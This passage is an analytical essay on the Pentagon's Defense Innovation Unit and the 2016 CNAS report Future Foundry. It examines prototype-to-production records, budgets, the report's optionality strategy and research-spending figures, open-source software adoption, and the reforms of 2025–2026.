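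Over the same period, DIU made 450 prototype awards worth about $1.7 billion. Of these, 62, or about 14 percent, led to production, though some of the others were still under way. DIU put its success rate at 51 percent, counting only projects that had completed at least one prototype.

More recent totals come from DIU's director at the time, Doug Beck, who had led the office's military reservists in 2016 while working at Apple. Beck (2025), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, told Congress that DIU had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion, with a success rate of 56 percent. Another 13 products had moved to production in fiscal year 2024.

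DIU does fairly well at finding new partners. Beck said that 32 percent of its vendors had never worked for the Pentagon before and that more than 91 percent were "nontraditional". The second figure is weaker evidence, because a company can count as nontraditional if it has not held a contract subject to the full government accounting rules in the past year.

It is harder to tell how much equipment reached the troops. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) counts a prototype as a success when it leads to a production or service contract with a government agency, according to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*. DIU valued those contracts at $5.5 billion, but that is the most agencies could spend under them. Actual spending can be much lower. In 2018 REAN Cloud won a DIU production contract worth up to $950 million to move military software to the cloud. Oracle protested, and the Pentagon cut the contract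 to $65 million before GAO ruled.

### An undersea drone and a refueling app

The last step can take years, as it did for one autonomy project. The Navy wanted a small underwater drone to find and identify objects on the seabed, mainly for clearing mines. DIU and its partners spent $16.9 million on prototypes, two of which were complete in 2019. The Navy did not award a production contract until 2023, when it chose the REMUS 300 to replace an older model.

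This is a practical answer to a real problem, but four years passed between the finished prototype and a production contract. FitzGerald had described this gap to the Senate. The contract went to Huntington Ingalls, an existing Pentagon partner that also builds aircraft carriers.

An AI project moved faster. A small company, Teleidoscope, took 18 months to supply a system that recognizes aircraft for the air defenses around Washington. The Pentagon then provided $16.8 million from a special fund, and DIU said this brought the new cameras into service several years sooner. So funding made a large difference to the schedule even when the technology was ready and the military wanted it.

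DIUx's best-known success changed how part of the Air Force worked, though it involved little or no AI. During the air war against the Islamic State, its team took 132 days and $1.5 million to build an app for planning up to 1,500 refuelings a day. Kirchhoff compared this with a ten-year, $750 million program that had failed to deliver the same thing. The comparison probably overstates the app's advantage, because the larger program was meant to do much more. But the app impressed the Air Force's chief of staff, who set up a software unit called Kessel Run and put the app's project manager in charge. By 2022 the unit had replaced the whole command system at the operations center in Qatar where the app began.

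### Why the successes stayed small

Kirchhoff argued that DIUx and similar offices had "stunning successes" but had not meaningfully changed how the Pentagon adopts new technology or buys large systems. As a former partner, he might have been expected to claim more, but he was also arguing for a DIU budget of $1 billion a year, so he had a reason to say that the existing budget was too small to work.

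Beck came to a similar view from inside DIU. In CNAS's *DIU 3.0* (2024), he admitted that the military had "rarely adopted" DIU's prototypes widely enough to affect its most important war plans. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, had been blunter in 2022, saying that anyone who heard a good story about a DIU project should "ask them when it's going into production". Kirchhoff replied that Ukraine was already using commercial drones, satellites and software to great effect. He was right about Ukraine, but his reply didn't address LaPlante's point about what the Pentagon was buying.

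Leadership was part of the explanation. FitzGerald's fear that a new administration would close the office did not come true. Defense Secretary James Mattis visited in 2017 and promised to keep it, and in 2018 the Pentagon dropped "Experimental" from the office's name. But that year DIU began reporting to Michael Griffin, the research chief, instead of the secretary. According to Kirchhoff, Griffin thought little of Silicon Valley's technology. DIU did not report directly to the secretary again until 2023.

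Congress was doubtful at first. Katherine Blakeley, an analyst quoted in CSBA's *DIUx going broke, but that might not be bad*, described "a considerable strain of skepticism" about whether DIUx could bring in new companies and get their technology to the troops. AIP's *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform* includes the similar judgment that Congress "at times wavered" in funding the office. Later the Pentagon was more reluctant than Congress to fund it. Kirchhoff complained that the Biden administration kept asking for less than Congress would give, and even at its highest, DIU's spending was about 0.01 percent of the defense budget.

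DIU had so little money of its own that it depended on its customers, other parts of the Pentagon, which paid more than 90 percent of the cost of its prototypes through 2023. The advantage was that somebody in the military usually wanted the product. But officials told GAO that even when a prototype worked, the program office might struggle to find long-term funding. FitzGerald had been right about the unused authorities, but on resources the record fits his June speech better than his May article.

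The budget of DIU and its component offices has since grown from $87 million in fiscal year 2022 to $983 million in 2024. The 2024 figure includes $589 million that Congress added for getting products into use. Beck said that $15 million of the new money helped the Army go from an idea for a small drone to the first deliveries in six months. The request for 2027 is $956 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

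### When the workaround became the rule

DIU's way of writing contracts has spread further than its products. Since 2025 this former workaround has been the Pentagon's default for buying software, but the change does not reach everything FitzGerald called the core. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2026), Owen West, then DIU's director, told Congress that new companies still get stuck on security approvals, access to classified facilities and testing, and that the office would have to "depend on our Service partners" to buy in large numbers.

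It is also unclear how much military equipment the new contracts produce. The Pentagon as a whole committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements of this general type in fiscal year 2024, but GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how many had led to production. It tracked production agreements made under the same flexible authority, which totaled $2 billion, but not ordinary contracts that followed a prototype.

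DIU had a similar problem measuring its own results. GAO found that three of DIU's five earlier performance goals had no consistent target or deadline. In 2023 DIU took on the more ambitious aim of filling the military's most critical gaps, and a year later it still had no measurable goals for doing so. DIU accepted all six of GAO's recommendations and said in May 2025 that a working group would set targets. GAO lists all six as open, though its latest dated update is from that month.

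West promised in May 2026 that DIU would "measure everything". He also said that the only transition that matters is combat power in the hands of troops, which is a stricter standard than a signed contract. This standard is close to FitzGerald's test of ten years earlier, but West's prepared testimony included no figure for it. His example of buying in quantity was the Drone Dominance Program, which has $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. Military operators judge the drones in four rounds of competition, and the companies must deliver more drones at lower prices each round.

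West did not stay long enough to report the results. In July, Bennet (2026) reported in *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment* that West was cutting the office's technology priorities from seven to three. Vincent (2026) reported in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* that by October West had taken leave to help with the Pentagon's new push on autonomous warfare. Metz is at least the third person to lead DIU since Beck resigned in August 2025.

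## Future Foundry: a strategy of many options instead of a few breakthroughs

FitzGerald made his most complete proposal, *Future Foundry*, in December 2016, a month before the Obama administration left office. He wrote it with Sander and Jacqueline Parziale, a researcher in his program at CNAS. They argued that "the department's challenge is not in identifying new technologies" but in maturing them, integrating them into the force and turning them into a military advantage.

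FitzGerald had told the Senate something similar a year earlier, but he now had a different explanation and a different remedy.

### From acquisition to strategy

At the Senate hearing, FitzGerald had talked mostly about contracts, rules and export controls. "Future Foundry", which he later wrote with co-authors, said the acquisition system "functions reasonably well for its intended purpose" and had recently improved. As evidence of the improvement, it cited a review by Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, of his own work.

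*Future Foundry* argued that the real problem was the Pentagon's strategy. The Pentagon was still trying to get its advantage from a small number of superior weapons, as it had in the Cold War. Buying such weapons faster would not help much if a rival had already found a way around them. Mehta (2016), in *Strategy, Not Acquisition Reform, Central to Maintain DoD Tech Edge*, pointed out that this argument went against the recent focus of the Pentagon and Congress on speeding up purchases.

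The authors talked about strategy partly because they feared that the most senior officials would not act on something that sounded like a matter of procedures and organization charts.

Their diagnosis is not entirely consistent. They also wrote that almost yearly reforms since 1986 had improved the acquisition system's results very little, and that people who worked in acquisition broadly agreed it was flawed. They probably meant that the system is adequate for a submarine but bad for a small drone, which would reconcile the two views. But then acquisition is still a large part of the problem, and one of their main proposals was a new way of buying things.

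### How the optionality strategy would work

FitzGerald and his co-authors called their alternative an optionality strategy. The Pentagon would start by building a much more varied portfolio of equipment, from expensive systems such as stealthy uncrewed strike aircraft to cheap ones it could use in large numbers, such as drone swarms. They noted that the Air Force flew 14 different fighters between 1950 and 1960, about three times as many as in 2016.

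Each investment would reduce a risk elsewhere in the portfolio. If an enemy learned to jam remotely piloted aircraft, for example, the military would want something that could navigate without a radio link. Managers would keep adjusting the mix as threats and technology changed, and buy more of whatever worked best.

The military would then develop several concepts of operations for the equipment. A commander could assemble a force for a particular mission based on cost, politics and the enemy's sophistication. An adversary would have to gather intelligence on all these combinations and find a way to counter each one. The United States would draw its advantage from the whole portfolio, so it would not need to win every contest between individual weapons.

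"Future Foundry" explained the logic with a 1994 passage by John Warden, an Air Force colonel. The Air Force had just over 60 F-117 stealth aircraft, but Warden thought other countries had to react as if it had many hundreds. But the F-117 flew within a narrow, well-known range of speeds and altitudes, so an enemy could design defenses for that range. Warden proposed an F-118 and an F-119 that would fly at very different speeds and altitudes, where those defenses would probably not work. The Air Force would need only a squadron or two of each. He imagined ten to fifteen kinds of aircraft, spacecraft and information systems, "all radically different".

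The example shows how a small fleet can force an enemy into a large expense, but it leaves out what the fleet costs its owner. Designing an aircraft costs about the same whether the Air Force buys 40 or 400, so buying only a squadron or two of each type would make every aircraft very expensive. The enemy might also avoid the expense by attacking something all the types depend on, such as airfields or communications. Warden's logic works better for cheap drones, or for new software on existing aircraft, than for another F-117.

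### Four markets

To stop the Pentagon from treating all technology alike, the authors divided its suppliers into four markets, each of which needed its own approach:

- Military-unique systems with constrained competition, such as aircraft carriers, submarines and nuclear weapons. The Pentagon should go on planning these over decades. Few autonomous systems belong here, though a very large uncrewed submarine might.
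- Military-unique systems with viable competition, such as combat aircraft, armored vehicles and command networks. The authors put military-unique uncrewed systems in this group, and a stealthy strike drone would be one.
- Military-adapted commercial technology, meaning civilian products modified for military use. A small commercial drone with a military radio and autopilot would fit.
- Purely commercial technology, such as software, mobile devices and all-terrain vehicles. An ordinary camera drone that a unit uses as it comes would belong here.

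The Pentagon had no policy or buying process designed for commercial technology adapted to military use. According to Carberry (2016), in *DOD needs new strategy to regain technological edge*, *Future Foundry* proposed keeping the existing system and adding a pathway for prototyping new systems and adapting commercial products, which the Pentagon would then buy in limited numbers.

Congress had already created a similar route in the defense law for fiscal year 2016. MITRE's *Middle Tier and Rapid Acquisition Pathways* (2018) explains that programs on this route skip the usual requirements process. Prototyping programs have to give the military something usable within five years. If the technology is already proven, production has to begin within six months. The route is open to any suitable program rather than reserved for adapted commercial products, and its five-year limit for prototypes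 is long for a small drone.

### AI as one bet among many

The authors listed Work's five building blocks and added directed energy, advanced manufacturing, quantum computing, materials science and biotechnology. They saw this variety as a difficulty because budgets were tight and the Pentagon would soon face large bills for modernizing its nuclear and conventional forces. They did not single out AI as the technology that would decide the next war.

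*Future Foundry* also rejected depending on any "leap ahead" technology, one that puts a military a generation ahead of its rivals. It said the Pentagon should exploit a breakthrough if it got one, but that "the costs, risk, and hubris" of relying on one were unacceptable. FitzGerald had told the Senate that no single capability would work against every enemy.

This was a real difference from Work, though smaller than it may seem. Work had conceded that AI would not give the United States a lasting lead, but he still put it at the center of his plans. Future Foundry's strategy would have funded AI as one part of the portfolio. An article in Foreign Affairs (2026) supports this caution, predicting that the United States will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

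### Checking the research figures

Future Foundry supported its case by comparing research spending over four decades. In constant 2015 dollars, the Pentagon's research budget had grown from $37 billion to $66 billion, which the paper called an increase of roughly 175 percent. The increase is actually about 78 percent. The paper's figure seems to come from dividing the new budget by the old one without subtracting the original 100 percent.

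They wrote that research spending worldwide had grown by over 1,875 percent, more than ten times as fast. This figure appears to ignore inflation. United Nations University's *The overall scope of R&D statistics among developing countries* puts the world total for 1973 at $97 billion in the prices of the time. The US National Science Foundation's *Research and Development* puts it at $1.918 trillion in 2015, an increase of 1,877 percent.

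American consumer prices rose a little more than fivefold over that period, so the 1973 total was worth about $520 billion in 2015 dollars. On that basis, world research spending grew by about 270 percent, or three and a half times as fast as the Pentagon's. This estimate is still rough, because the 2015 total adjusts for price differences between countries and because the Soviet bloc, which accounted for a third of the 1973 total, may have overstated its spending.

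The argument still holds, but it is less dramatic. The Pentagon's share of the world total fell from about 7 percent to a little over 3 percent. It never paid for most of the world's research, though in the 1970s it dominated particular fields such as microprocessors.

*Future Foundry* also aimed to make better use of "almost $2 trillion of global commercial" research. That figure is close to the NSF's total for all global research, including work by governments and universities, so the commercial part must be smaller. Rivals also control some of it. China's share of world research spending rose from 4 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2023, according to *Against All Odds, Global R&D Has Grown Close to USD 3 Trillion*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

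### Open-source software: free to use, hard to adopt

A varied portfolio is only useful if its parts can work together, and "Future Foundry" relied mainly on software to achieve this. It called for open architectures, which let engineers add or replace parts easily, and more open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse. FitzGerald had published a separate report on open-source software in August 2016. Such software is a good test of his argument because the technology already existed and much of it was free.

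FitzGerald, Levin and Parziale (2016), in *Open Source Software & the Department of Defense*, found that the Pentagon already used plenty of open-source software. Predator drones and their ground stations, for example, ran on Linux after Windows-based systems had proved vulnerable to malware. A DARPA-funded team built a flight controller for small quadcopters from an open-source autopilot. Testers with full access to the code tried to break into it for six weeks and found no security flaws.

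But the Pentagon had no systematic way of using such software. The paper said that "the primary hurdle is cultural" and described four specific obstacles. Many officials wrongly believed that using open-source code meant revealing their changes to adversaries. Officials used to hierarchy and formal requirements were also uncomfortable with software that volunteers develop from the bottom up. No rule banned open-source software, but getting it through requirements, security approval and contracting was difficult, and security approval could take longer than writing the software. Finally, companies that sold proprietary software had lobbyists, trade associations and jobs for retiring officials, while the open-source community had nothing comparable.

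Future Foundry recommended making open-source software the default and requiring special approval for anything proprietary. Some of the report's supporters had a stake in its conclusions. DARPA, whose projects it praised, helped make it possible, and the chairman of Red Hat, which sells open-source products, wrote the foreword.

The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought the obstacles were more than misunderstandings. Open-source software improves because many people work on it, but the Pentagon would have to limit military projects to people with security clearances. Defense companies might see shared code as a threat to their long contracts, and some could leave the market or merge, reducing competition. Agencies might also keep their best tools to themselves.

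These objections are stronger against the Pentagon developing its own software in the open than against its using open-source software from outside. The Predator, for example, can benefit from the work of the worldwide community that maintains Linux while the Air Force keeps its own additions secret.

In August 2016 the White House budget office told agencies to release at least 20 percent of their new custom code as open source for three years, and Congress later required the Pentagon to take part. By July 2019 the Pentagon had released less than 10 percent, according to GAO's *DOD Needs to Fully Implement Program for Piloting Open Source Software* (2019). That figure is uncertain because the Pentagon had no full inventory of its code and its staff could not agree on how to measure it. Two months after the chief information officer sent out instructions, GAO interviewed officials responsible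 for software in 11 parts of the department, and seven did not know about the legal requirement.

The Pentagon replied that most of its custom code was for weapons and too sensitive to release. GAO answered that the Pentagon could exclude such code when choosing what to release. Officials in eight of the 11 components thought the security risks of open-source software were manageable, and a manager at one agency reported saving $20 million a year by replacing a commercial product. This supports FitzGerald's view that the Pentagon can fail to adopt something useful for non-technical reasons. But the pilot program measured how much code the Pentagon gave away, which is weak evidence of how well it used other people's code.

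### Objections to the larger plan

A wider portfolio would be harder to pay for and manage. The Diplomat's *Is This What the Pentagon’s ‘Third Offset’ Has Been Missing All Along?* (2016) compared the idea to the Air Force's "Century" series, the fighters of the 1950s and early 1960s numbered from F-100 up. The F-101 began as an interceptor and became a good reconnaissance aircraft. The F-102 disappointed, but the F-106 took over its job. Three others failed at or before the prototype stage. The Pentagon later came to prefer one aircraft for many jobs, partly because supplying several types in the field is more confusing and expensive.

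In CNAS's *Future Foundry* (2016), FitzGerald and his co-authors replied that the strategy "need not increase" the total defense budget. They said the Pentagon could make better use of commercial research, manage its running costs better and lose less money on canceled programs, which had cost it between $58 billion and $116 billion from 1997 to 2015. According to the paper's notes, the lower figure is the research money the Pentagon spent on major programs it later canceled, and the higher one also covers programs it cut short.

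Spread over 19 years, that is about $3 billion to $6 billion a year. Saving some of it would help but would not pay for many new aircraft. The strategy also requires the Pentagon to try more things and drop the ones that do badly, so the Pentagon would probably cancel more programs, even if each was smaller. Carberry reported that the authors wanted to set up the new processes "in anticipation of future budgetary flexibility", which suggests they expected to need extra money eventually.

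"Future Foundry" accepts that critics have valid concerns about management, new business partners and integrating so much software. It responds that earlier strategies were just as ambitious, since one produced the first nuclear weapon and another GPS and the internet. Those examples show that the United States can do difficult things, but the reply is weak because the atomic bomb was a huge, concentrated effort to achieve a single breakthrough, and the paper argues against depending on breakthroughs.

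Carberry complained that the 42-page paper was thorough on what to change and why, but did not clearly explain how to overcome the inertia that had stopped earlier reforms. Future Foundry did offer a plan of sorts, which was for the next defense secretary to announce the new strategy within 100 days and persuade Congress, industry and the Pentagon to follow it. If the secretary did not, Congress could push by setting the results it wanted, and companies could adapt on their own. But Carberry's complaint stands, because the paper also acknowledged that recent history gave no reason to expect the Pentagon to change its strategy.

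### What the Pentagon did next

In February 2018 the Pentagon split its acquisition, technology and logistics office in two. One new office took charge of research and engineering, and the other of buying and maintaining equipment. FitzGerald worked on the reorganization but did not cause the split, which Congress had approved in a bill it passed shortly before "Future Foundry" came out. The change gave new technology a senior advocate. It also put developers and buyers under different chiefs, which may have made it harder to move technology from development to purchase.

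Larger changes came in November 2025 under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon abolished its slow requirements process, replaced separate program offices with managers responsible for whole portfolios, and told the services to buy more as commercial companies do, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Portfolio managers are close to what FitzGerald and his co-authors had in mind, but *Future Foundry* emphasizes variety above all, and a manager can still run a portfolio of very similar weapons.

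In January 2026 Hegseth issued two memos, one on AI and one on the Pentagon's innovation offices. He assigned commercial technology to DIU, military-unique technology to DARPA, and new operational concepts to the Strategic Capabilities Office, which had specialized in finding new uses for existing weapons. All three offices now answer to a single technology chief, Emil Michael.

This resembles the distinction between markets in "Future Foundry". It also gives somebody the job of working out how to use new equipment, which FitzGerald had wanted since at least 2014. However, concepts and technology could develop separately, whereas he and his co-authors wanted them to match. Mike Brown, a former DIU director, welcomed the changes because the number of innovation offices had become confusing, but he wanted to see whether the offices could deliver results.

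The AI memo calls for redesigning the Pentagon's work around AI. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, compared this approach to electricity, which many systems need. He hoped the Pentagon would stop creating AI programs and create "programs that use AI" instead. On this view, most of the portfolio would use AI, which makes integration even more important. Clark also noted that the strategy did not address how operators would know when to trust an AI system's results.

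"Future Foundry" warned against betting on a handful of technologies, but the Pentagon has moved away from that advice. Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, told Congress that he had cut its list of critical technology areas from 14 to six because the longer list had made it impossible to set priorities. The six include AI, directed energy and hypersonic weapons. The Pentagon could still build many different systems from six kinds of technology, but Michael's main aim was focus rather than the variety that "Future Foundry" recommended.

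The early results are mostly about use and spending. About 3 million people had access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, and 1.4 million of them used it in its first five months. They entered 65 million prompts, about 46 each, so many of them probably used it only occasionally. Nine writers in an Army corps used it to write a full operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes six to nine months. That saved a lot of staff time, but an exercise cannot show how well the plan would work in a war.

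Michael also reported that a fund for getting proven technology to troops had spent more than $800 million on 32 projects in a year. It addresses the gap FitzGerald had described to the Senate between a working prototype and regular production. That spending averages about $25 million per project, enough to buy useful numbers of a small drone or sensor, but a military service would still have to find the money to keep buying them.
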